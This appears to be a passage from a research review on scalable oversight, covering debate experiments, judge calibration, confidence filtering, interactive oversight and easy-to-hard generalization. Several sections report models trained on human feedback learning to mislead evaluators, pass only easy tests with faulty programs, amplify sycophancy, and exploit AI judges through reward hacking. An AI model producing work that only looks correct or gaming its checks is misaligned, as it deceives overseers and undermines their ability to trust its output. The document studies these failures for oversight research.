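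Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates that the judge could interrupt with questions. The debaters, mostly students from a university debating team, could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the system marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy only partway through the study.

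This experiment also measured whether judges knew when they were right. Judges gave a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them by

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Under this rule, judges score best on average when they report their true confidence. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 80% of the time and always says 80% averages −0.72. The same judge would average −1.34 by always saying 99%, because each confident mistake loses 6.6 points. Even with this incentive and feedback after every debate, judges were well calibrated overall but overconfident when they were most certain, and a filter that discards uncertain labels would keep the labels they were most certain about.

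When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to appear. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which stronger debaters should do less often. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which stronger consultants should do more often. These figures support the prediction that debate's advantage over consultancy will grow as AI systems get stronger, but the experiment did not test it.

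*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two 2024 studies that helped clarify when debate is useful. Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the debaters and the judge had the same information. The best evidence for debate up to that point therefore concerned judges who lacked information. A genuine quotation can fill that gap, but it does not help a judge who lacks the skill to follow a difficult proof.

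### Judges with beliefs of their own

Real judges often begin with an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. They judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning AI advisers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, with a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of their final answers were still right.

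Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, which is clearly better but only slightly below 0.25. Judges also remained overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% confident.

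The largest of these debate experiments with people, by Carro and colleagues, had 507 participants across five versions. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without privileged access to the answer. In the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy did not improve it. Guessing would give 50%, so more than half of the gain only brought people up to chance.

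This study tested confidence filtering directly, by pooling the judgments people made after reading debates and discarding those below a confidence threshold.

| Labels kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of 75 or more out of 100 | 74.0% |
| Confidence of 85 or more out of 100 | 75.0% |

Confidence helped predict accuracy, but the strictest threshold kept only 27.6% of the judgments, and a quarter of those were wrong. Combining judges had the advantage of keeping every case. When groups voted after debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Further discussion within groups did not improve accuracy.

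Debate may help most in the cases that a filter would drop. People who began with low confidence improved about 4 points more than confident people, though Carro and colleagues could not rule out chance. The benefit also seems to depend on a human judge, since most of the weaker AI models they tested as judges did not gain significantly from the same debates.

### Sending a model's doubtful cases to people

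Developers can also use a model's confidence to decide which items people should label. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The task was to mark each of 1,918 sentences from AI-written answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. Overall, it was right 87.7% of the time, versus 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using human labels for those sentences and AI labels for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

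The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. The only one that reliably improved accuracy showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning, verdict or confidence. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. It improved on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on those it had got wrong. When raters also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly but worse on the others, so the overall benefit disappeared. Showing two opposing AI arguments made no measurable difference.

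*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns of the same problem. If a persuasive explanation leads people to defer to the AI, there is no point in asking them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found that judges were hard to help when they could see the output of a mostly correct AI system.

With votes from raters who saw the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Discarding the 280 doubtful sentences would have left AI labels that were about 92% correct, so asking people kept all the difficult cases and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Jain and colleagues measured the raters' accuracy but not their calibration, so a developer could not tell from these results which of the 280 human labels to trust.

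Some of the final improvement may have come from practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined system reached 90.3% when the raters had no assistance. Showing the raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Help that works for beginners may therefore need to change or stop as they improve.

### Interactive oversight in software design

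In all of these experiments, people judge a finished answer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use decomposition before a model builds anything. A user begins with a short request, such as a website for sharing recipes. The system divides the project into a tree of smaller decisions and works through them one at a time, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. It records each preference and uses it to revise the remaining questions. At the end, a model writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

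Users can answer "don't care" if a question doesn't matter to them or "don't know" if they don't understand it. This lets them abstain much more selectively than a filter would. Someone who could not confidently approve a complete design might still answer most of the small questions, and the developer would lose only the remaining answers.

To test the method, the researchers collected information about real websites and had a model write a requirements document for each. This document served as the user's hidden intention. The score is the share of its requirements that the new document meets.

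| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best in all three rows, though its lead over the coding tool was only 0.021 with Claude. These results come from 37 test cases in which one AI model simulated the user and another graded the documents. The simulated user was given the hidden intention, so the questions may have been easier for it than for a real person with only a vague idea. In a separate trial, one real non-expert completed 10 cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but this is weaker evidence than beating another method would be.

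The study did not measure whether users knew when their choices were right. In one published conversation, the system asked a real user to make three choices and rate their confidence in each. The user accepted the recommended option for two, picked global coverage for the third, and gave no confidence ratings. When users accept recommendations because they are unsure, the model's decision is recorded as a human choice.

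Zhou and colleagues also trained the system that asks the questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629 when GPT-5 wrote the documents. Adding a reward based on the hidden requirements raised it to 0.659, so user feedback alone produced less than a third of the total gain.

### Approval is not the same as correctness

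A serious objection to any method that ends with a person's approval is that a model may learn to produce work that only looks correct. Helping the judges changes what the model has to do to win approval, but it may still win approval with persuasive, misleading arguments, as some models learn to do. A project's demonstrations could then be impressive because its outputs were selected to impress people.

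Sandwiching answers this objection by measuring success against expert judgment or an answer key. Because the non-experts have access to neither, a model cannot pass merely by pleasing them. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the answer key exposed the 16 wrong exam answers that the group had given with the highest confidence.

But most of these experiments tested people with a fixed model. They did not train a model to win the assisted judges' approval and then check whether its answers had become worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer, reporting that training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns high scores by exploiting weaknesses in the judge. The result is encouraging, but the judges were AI models. Carro and colleagues also cite another 2026 experiment in which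 debaters learned to exploit an AI judge even as accuracy in mathematics improved.

The expert check is also unavailable for tasks that nobody can do. Hindsight can sometimes replace it, since anyone can check a one-year forecast after a year, but running code to find out whether it is safe would be dangerous. Researchers could instead test across many fields whether the same method helps beginners match intermediates and intermediates match experts, and hope that it keeps working a little beyond the best humans. There is reason to be cautious about extending that pattern very far. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of several oversight methods, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

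## Does a judge's confidence show that a label is right?

The worked example in the first section assumed that the judge's confidence perfectly separates easy cases from hard ones. Real judges, including people who have help, are sometimes confident but wrong, and a confidence filter keeps those wrong labels. The filter therefore helps more when confidence matches correctness more closely.

### Calibration and ranking

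Calibration compares stated confidence with accuracy over many labels. Ranking compares individual labels, and is good when the judge states more confidence in right labels than in wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example that shows the difference. A judge who is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use the scores to pick out the right labels. A judge who states 64% on every right label and 62% on every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated.

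A filter needs confidence scores that rank the cases well. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that if a correction changes the scores but preserves their order, a developer who keeps the top 60% of cases will keep the same ones. In their experiments on image classifiers, a standard correction called temperature scaling made stated confidence more accurate but barely improved the selection. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) proves that when an AI judge picks the best of several answers, an order-preserving correction likewise leaves the top choice unchanged, except for ties. Better ranking requires new information about each case, such as the hidden states that trust functions use.

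Calibration matters when a developer wants to promise that a certain share of the retained labels are right. If the scores are calibrated, that share equals the average confidence of the retained labels. With the judge who states 62% and 64%, a developer who takes the numbers at face value and sets a threshold of 90% would have no labels left. A threshold of 63% would keep only correct labels, but the developer would need some true labels to discover that.

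The usual ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. For models answering factual questions, Yona and colleagues found published scores mostly between 70% and 85%. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a ranking score of 71%. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, that leaves about 360 of the 750 right ones and 19 of the 250 wrong ones. With a ranking score of 85%, reaching the same error rate would still mean discarding about 28% of the right answers. The loss fell below 5% only when the ranking score reached 95%, which Yona and colleagues describe as far above that of any method reported for questions of this kind.

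### A hundred confident mistakes

In the earlier example, the filter kept the 600 easy cases and removed all 400 hard ones. Suppose instead that the judge is confidently wrong on 100 of the hard cases, perhaps because a common kind of security hole looks like ordinary code. The filter now keeps these 100 wrong labels along with the 600 easy ones.

| Training set | Labels kept | Right | Wrong | Purity | Hard cases lost | Ranking score |
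|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 810 | 190 | 81% | 0 | |
| Filter, judge unsure of every hard case | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% | 400 | 77% |
| Filter, judge confidently wrong on 100 | 700 | 570 | 130 | 81% | 300 | 51% |

The filter deleted 300 hard cases but barely increased purity. If judges had made 104 or more confident mistakes, purity would be lower than with no filter. An ideal filter, which accepts every right label before any wrong one, could have kept 700 labels without an error.

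After filtering, the labels on hard cases are less accurate than the overall purity suggests. All 100 that remain are wrong, while 240 of the 300 discarded (80%) were right, so a student trained without the filter would have seen more right labels than wrong ones on these cases. If the remaining wrong labels share a pattern, the easy cases may contain nothing to contradict it.

If the judge had claimed 95% confidence on these 700 labels, recalibration would lower that figure to 81%. The developer would at least know that the filter had achieved nothing, but the filter would still keep the same 700 labels.

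### What people's confidence follows

More confident judgments are often more accurate. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) reports a study in which 38 people judged which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd item and stated their confidence. Koriat then paired them for the analysis, without letting them talk, and took the more confident person's answer each time. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

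The result reversed on misleading questions. Koriat reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. The experiments deliberately included many pairs that most people get wrong.

| Pairs of lines or shapes | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

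On questions that most people got wrong, choosing the more confident person's answer was worse than relying on either member of the pair, and choosing the less confident person's answer was best. Participants were more confident in popular answers, even though they did not know what others had chosen. According to Koriat, a person answering a question draws on a sample of cues and feels sure when most of them point the same way. People share many of these cues, so they tend to feel sure of the same answers. For example, people have heard much more about Sydney than Canberra, so when two people are asked which is the capital of Australia, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

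This is a problem for developers who use agreement between annotators as a second check on confidence, because both favour the wrong label in misleading cases. Asking the same person again may not help either. When people repeated the line and shape tasks a week later, their two sets of answers were strongly correlated, and they were still more confident when they chose wrongly on the misleading pairs. Koriat's experiments included misleading pairs by design, so they do not show how common such cases are in real labelling. Confidence was useful on questions chosen to represent their subject fairly.

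When people judge an AI model's answers, their confidence also depends on how the model writes. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, after reading its explanation but without seeing the model's own confidence. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which was only 50% to 63%, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People became better calibrated, and better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence. This suggests that part of people's miscalibration came from how the answers were presented, which developers can change.

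### More checking, more confidence

*Confirmation bias* recorded people's accuracy and confidence as they evaluated a model they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In its first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

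Talking to the model made judges more confident in its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The odds they gave the answer typically rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Ranking answers by confidence therefore works somewhat better, because confidence rises more for right answers, but confidence in wrong answers also rises towards any fixed threshold.

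Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. They became more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Their probabilities also had a worse Brier score (0.376, against 0.329 for the other group; lower is better). The other group mostly deferred to the model with high confidence, which produces a good score while the model is right three times in four. Judges can therefore be well calibrated overall by trusting a reliable source, even if they cannot spot its mistakes.

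The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each question and spending about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%.

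The research again made participants more confident in the AI's answer, including when it was wrong, even in a group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people became surer of the final answer whenever they confirmed any of the claims supporting it, but a wrong answer can contain many true claims. So when a judge spends 20 minutes on a case and ends up more confident, that is weaker evidence that the label is right than it seems.

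### Training on the judge's confidence

The discussion so far assumes that the judge's mistakes don't change. But a model trained to win approval may learn to produce work that only looks correct. If confident approval earns a higher reward, training also favours whatever makes a judge confident, such as a long explanation or an invented statistic.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mathematically for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The argument applies to any trait of an answer. In the idealised version of training on human feedback, where the model maximises reward without moving too far from its starting point,

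share of an answer after training ∝ share before training × exp(β × reward)

Training makes a trait more common exactly when the trait is positively correlated with exp(β × reward) among the answers the model already gives, where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Training can't amplify a trait that the model never shows. It amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. When a model is trained on human preferences, the bias comes from the people who compared the answers.

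Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 10% are wrong but convincing, and 30% are obviously wrong. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and an obviously wrong one gets 0. The table uses β = 2.

| | Right | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| After, if a convincing wrong answer earns 1 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| After, if a convincing wrong answer earns 2 | 43% | 54% | 3% |

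In the second row, the judge can't tell convincing wrong answers from right ones. Training makes the model better, but the judge approves most of the remaining errors with full confidence. Checking the judge's confidence would have exposed three quarters of the wrong answers before training, but fewer than a third afterwards. In the third row, the judge finds some wrong answers more convincing than the right ones, and accuracy falls even though obvious mistakes almost disappear.

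The size of β matters too. Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization pressure, a few wrong answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, even if right answers earn more on average. Testing a lightly trained model may not reveal this problem. Generating many answers and returning the one with the highest reward has a similar effect without further training.

### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

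Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. For the story model, they used two reward models, one trained on general user preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

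Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people approved the models' work more often.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
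| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People also rated their confidence on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, they judged more of its wrong story answers correct with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the rise was mainly at 75%, perhaps because the evaluators knew the problems were hard. These ratings are not true probabilities, because the payment scheme was designed to discourage answers of 50%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first test.

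Later work has considerably weakened the story results. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the ICLR conference's blog site. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models never received the stories. The trained model therefore had little to learn except how to sound persuasive. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. They repeated only the setting with the general reward model, where training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

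Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming result is better supported. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but in the forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

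In the same post, the original researchers reply that withholding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. That is a reasonable way to represent a judge who cannot evaluate a task, but it does not justify withholding the story from the model being trained, since a capable future model would often know the right answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about training when neither the judge nor the model can find the truth than about ordinary training on human feedback.

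### Checking confidence on cases with known answers

A developer can check whether confident labels are right by using the threshold rule described earlier, which measures errors on a sample of cases with known answers. This is a good way to detect the problem caused by the hundred confident mistakes, as long as someone can find the right answers. A random sample of 100 from the 700 retained labels would contain about 19 errors, far more than the five expected at 95% purity.

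The check fails if the developer has answers only for easy cases. Suppose the judge is right on 95% of 300 such cases. The developer then expects 95% purity but gets 81%. Testing 3,000 more easy cases would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The check works only if the judge's errors on the known cases resemble its errors on the unknown ones. Koriat notes that an outside observer who cannot tell which answers are right also cannot tell the misleading questions from the ordinary ones.

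Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. As the images grew less like the training data, the filters fell further short of the ideal, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Such a shift typically worsens both calibration and ranking, so adjusting the threshold would not have been enough.

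Training the model can also put a check out of date. On the programming task, evaluators approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% afterwards, so a developer relying on the first figure would have underestimated how many wrong programs would pass. The known-answer cases need to include work from the current model, and people have to establish the right answers for that new work.

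When few correct answers are known, developers can plant errors and check whether the judge or a detector finds them. But planted errors may differ from natural ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage its code. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which nobody had told to mislead anyone.

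## Does training on easy cases carry over to hard ones?

With enough known answers, a developer can measure how accurate the retained labels are, but that accuracy doesn't show how the trained model will handle the cases the filter removed. Even if every retained label is right, a developer who trains only on confident labels is assuming that what the model learns from easy cases carries over to hard ones.

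Training on easy cases can fail to carry over to hard ones. Suppose a judge confidently labels the first two arithmetic expressions below but is unsure about the last two.

| Expression | Multiply first | Work from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 + 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 × 5 + 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 + 2 × 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 − 2 × 3 | 4 | 24 |

Both rules fit every label the filter keeps, and a million more expressions like the first two would not distinguish them. On the discarded expressions, one rule is always right and the other is always wrong. The rule a model learns depends on what it already knows and how the developer trains it. A model trained on many mathematics textbooks will probably multiply first. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the result similarly depends on the links between labelled and unlabelled cases.

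The earlier pair of rules, "this code works" and "this looks correct to a reviewer", is more worrying because the two agree wherever reviewers are reliable, and those are the cases a good confidence filter keeps. Models can learn the wrong rule from such a pair, as happened with most methods in Canavan and colleagues' test on political statements.

### Encouraging results from 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data. Their score is the supervision gap recovered:

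SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and without training. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the SGR is 0.8. The formula resembles the PGR, but its baseline is the same model without training rather than a weaker judge.

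Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six reflected difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh reflected how well weaker models learned to answer the question. In the main divisions between easy and hard, the "hard" questions were only modestly difficult.

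| Questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU) | High school | College |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | Combine 1 or 2 facts | Combine 4 or 5 facts |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with eight or ten easy examples in its prompt recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six human measures. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples worked as well as hard ones. The results were similar for smaller models and mostly held for other training methods, though they were weaker on grade-school mathematics.

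In one test, Hase and colleagues made the labels on hard questions wrong twice as often as those on easy questions. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on college exams than training on the hard ones. A developer choosing between clean easy labels and noisy hard labels may therefore do better with the easy ones, even if only performance on hard cases matters.

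Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. Hase and colleagues interpret their results this way too. They also acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the test questions during pretraining. Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college test questions, training on 8th-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, while training on 3rd-grade questions recovered 57%.

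### Reward models that judge harder work

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that judges answers might carry over to hard problems better than a model that writes them. They used problems from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They then trained a reward model to score each step of a solution, using labels only from the easy levels.

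The reward model's scores can then weight votes among several attempts at a hard problem. Suppose three attempts give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2 each, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 each. An ordinary vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 15 by 1.6 to 0.6. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five difficulty levels.

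Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at problems. They did this with two sets of example solutions. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Example solutions | Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4, with human labels on each step | Before | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
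| | After | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| From ChatGPT, with automatic labels on each step | Before | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| | After | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The final score of 34.0% beat the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels, but most of the improvement came on easy problems. On the roughly 260 hard problems, the trained models solved about seven more in the first case and three more in the second. Rewarding correct final answers on easy problems, without the reward model, had already produced most of that gain. With another training algorithm, adding hard questions scored by the reward model lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%.

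The voting results are therefore better evidence for Sun and colleagues' idea than the training results. They found something similar in programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on introductory problems solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one attempt. When a reward model, also trained only on introductory problems, chose among 16 attempts, the figure rose to 10.7%. At competition level, it rose from 0 to 3 out of 100.

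*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) also reports that reward models can generalize from easily checked mathematics to answers that are harder to verify. However, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that evidence for rewards that scale beyond human labels still comes mostly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check.

### Easy chess puzzles

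Burns and colleagues found a clearer failure in chess. They used puzzles with difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, with the correct first moves as labels. They then tested the models on all puzzles and separately on those rated above 2000.

Average accuracy rose compared with the models before training. On the hard puzzles, it stayed about the same or fell slightly. The benefit did reach somewhat beyond the training range, often up to a rating of 1500 or higher, before it disappeared. Every training label was right, so a better filter could not have fixed this. (The ratings were imperfect, because they described the whole puzzle while the models had to find only the first move.)

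The result also shows why average scores can mislead. The trust functions described earlier favoured lower-rated puzzles, and a student's score over all test puzzles would not reveal whether it had improved on the hardest ones. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train five models on mathematics problems, each at a single level of difficulty. The models had nearly identical average scores across the five levels, although those trained on easy levels struggled with hard problems.

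Burns and colleagues had no human ratings of difficulty for the language tasks, so they defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could answer it reliably. They held the number of training examples constant and again used only true labels. Including harder examples generally raised accuracy, unless they were too hard for the model being trained. Large models often did well after training on easy examples alone, which fits the results on exam questions better than those on chess.

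### Ten levels of difficulty

Most of these studies divide questions into two or three broad groups. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, made a finer division. For each of six benchmarks, they collected published results from more than 4,300 language models and estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

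P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two answers' scores. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap grew. Across large gaps, models often scored lower than they had before training. On a broad set of exam questions called MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest bin did well on the next few bins, but its scores fell quickly in the harder half.

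Results varied between benchmarks. Training produced almost no gain on ARC in any direction, while on grade-school mathematics the Qwen models transferred moderately well and the Llama models mostly didn't. Hard training data was no safer, since on one collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones.

Part of the decline may come from the training method. The models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, and further fine-tuning on plain answers can make such a model worse, whatever the difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues report an extreme case, in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 68.8% to 23.6% on MATH after fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training questions. Some of Kordi and colleagues' bins were also small, and those for ARC had only about 117 questions each. These problems make it harder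 to interpret scores below the untrained level, but they don't explain why transfer weakens steadily with distance.

### Difficult for whom?

Kordi and colleagues also compared their model-based difficulty with measures of difficulty for people, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps in grade-school mathematics. In other datasets the same two measures had negative correlations, of −0.08 for reasoning steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

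As a group, questions that people find hard still tend to be harder for models, but a person's difficulty with one question is a poor guide to whether a model will struggle with it. Hase and colleagues found that models were less accurate on harder questions by every measure of difficulty they used, although the measures often disagreed about which questions were hard. In competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and a difficulty estimate based on 35 models' answers.

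None of these measures is a judge's confidence. The closest evidence comes from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of studies in which language models graded students' short answers. It found that agreement between human graders did not reliably predict how well the models' grades matched human ones. It recommends using human agreement to check the quality of labels rather than to predict how a model will behave.

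Suppose a filter keeps the 60% of cases about which people are most confident. If human and model difficulty matched perfectly, the filter would discard every case in the model's four hardest bins. If they were unrelated, it would keep about 60% of every bin, including the hardest. The measured correlations are mostly closer to no relationship than to a perfect match, so the retained cases would include many that challenge the model, which favors filtering.

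But the same result means that a developer can't use human confidence to predict which discarded cases the model will get wrong, or to be sure that it will handle the cases people find easy. Even if the remaining cases vary in difficulty, they may not vary in subject matter. If people are unsure about every program with several interacting parts, the filter removes all such programs, including those that would be easy for a model.

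Developers also can't rely on a model to estimate which cases people will find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of how difficult questions were for students agreed more with one another than with students' results. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.34 with real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

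### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much harder the test cases were than the training cases. The gap between high-school and college exams is small compared with the gap between the easiest and hardest tenths of a benchmark, or between chess puzzles rated 1300 and those above 2000. In all three studies that varied the gap, training carried over well when it was small and less well when it was larger.

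The size of the gap depends on how researchers define difficulty. Questions that are easy for people include some that are hard for models, so a model trained on them still practices on some hard cases. Kordi and colleagues' bins remove that overlap, which makes them a stricter test of transfer, but human difficulty is closer to what a filter based on human labels would use.

The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on simple planning problems and tested them on longer ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on the longer problems, and reinforcement learning did best. That may be one reason Kordi and colleagues, who used plain fine-tuning, found less transfer than Hase and colleagues did with examples in a prompt.

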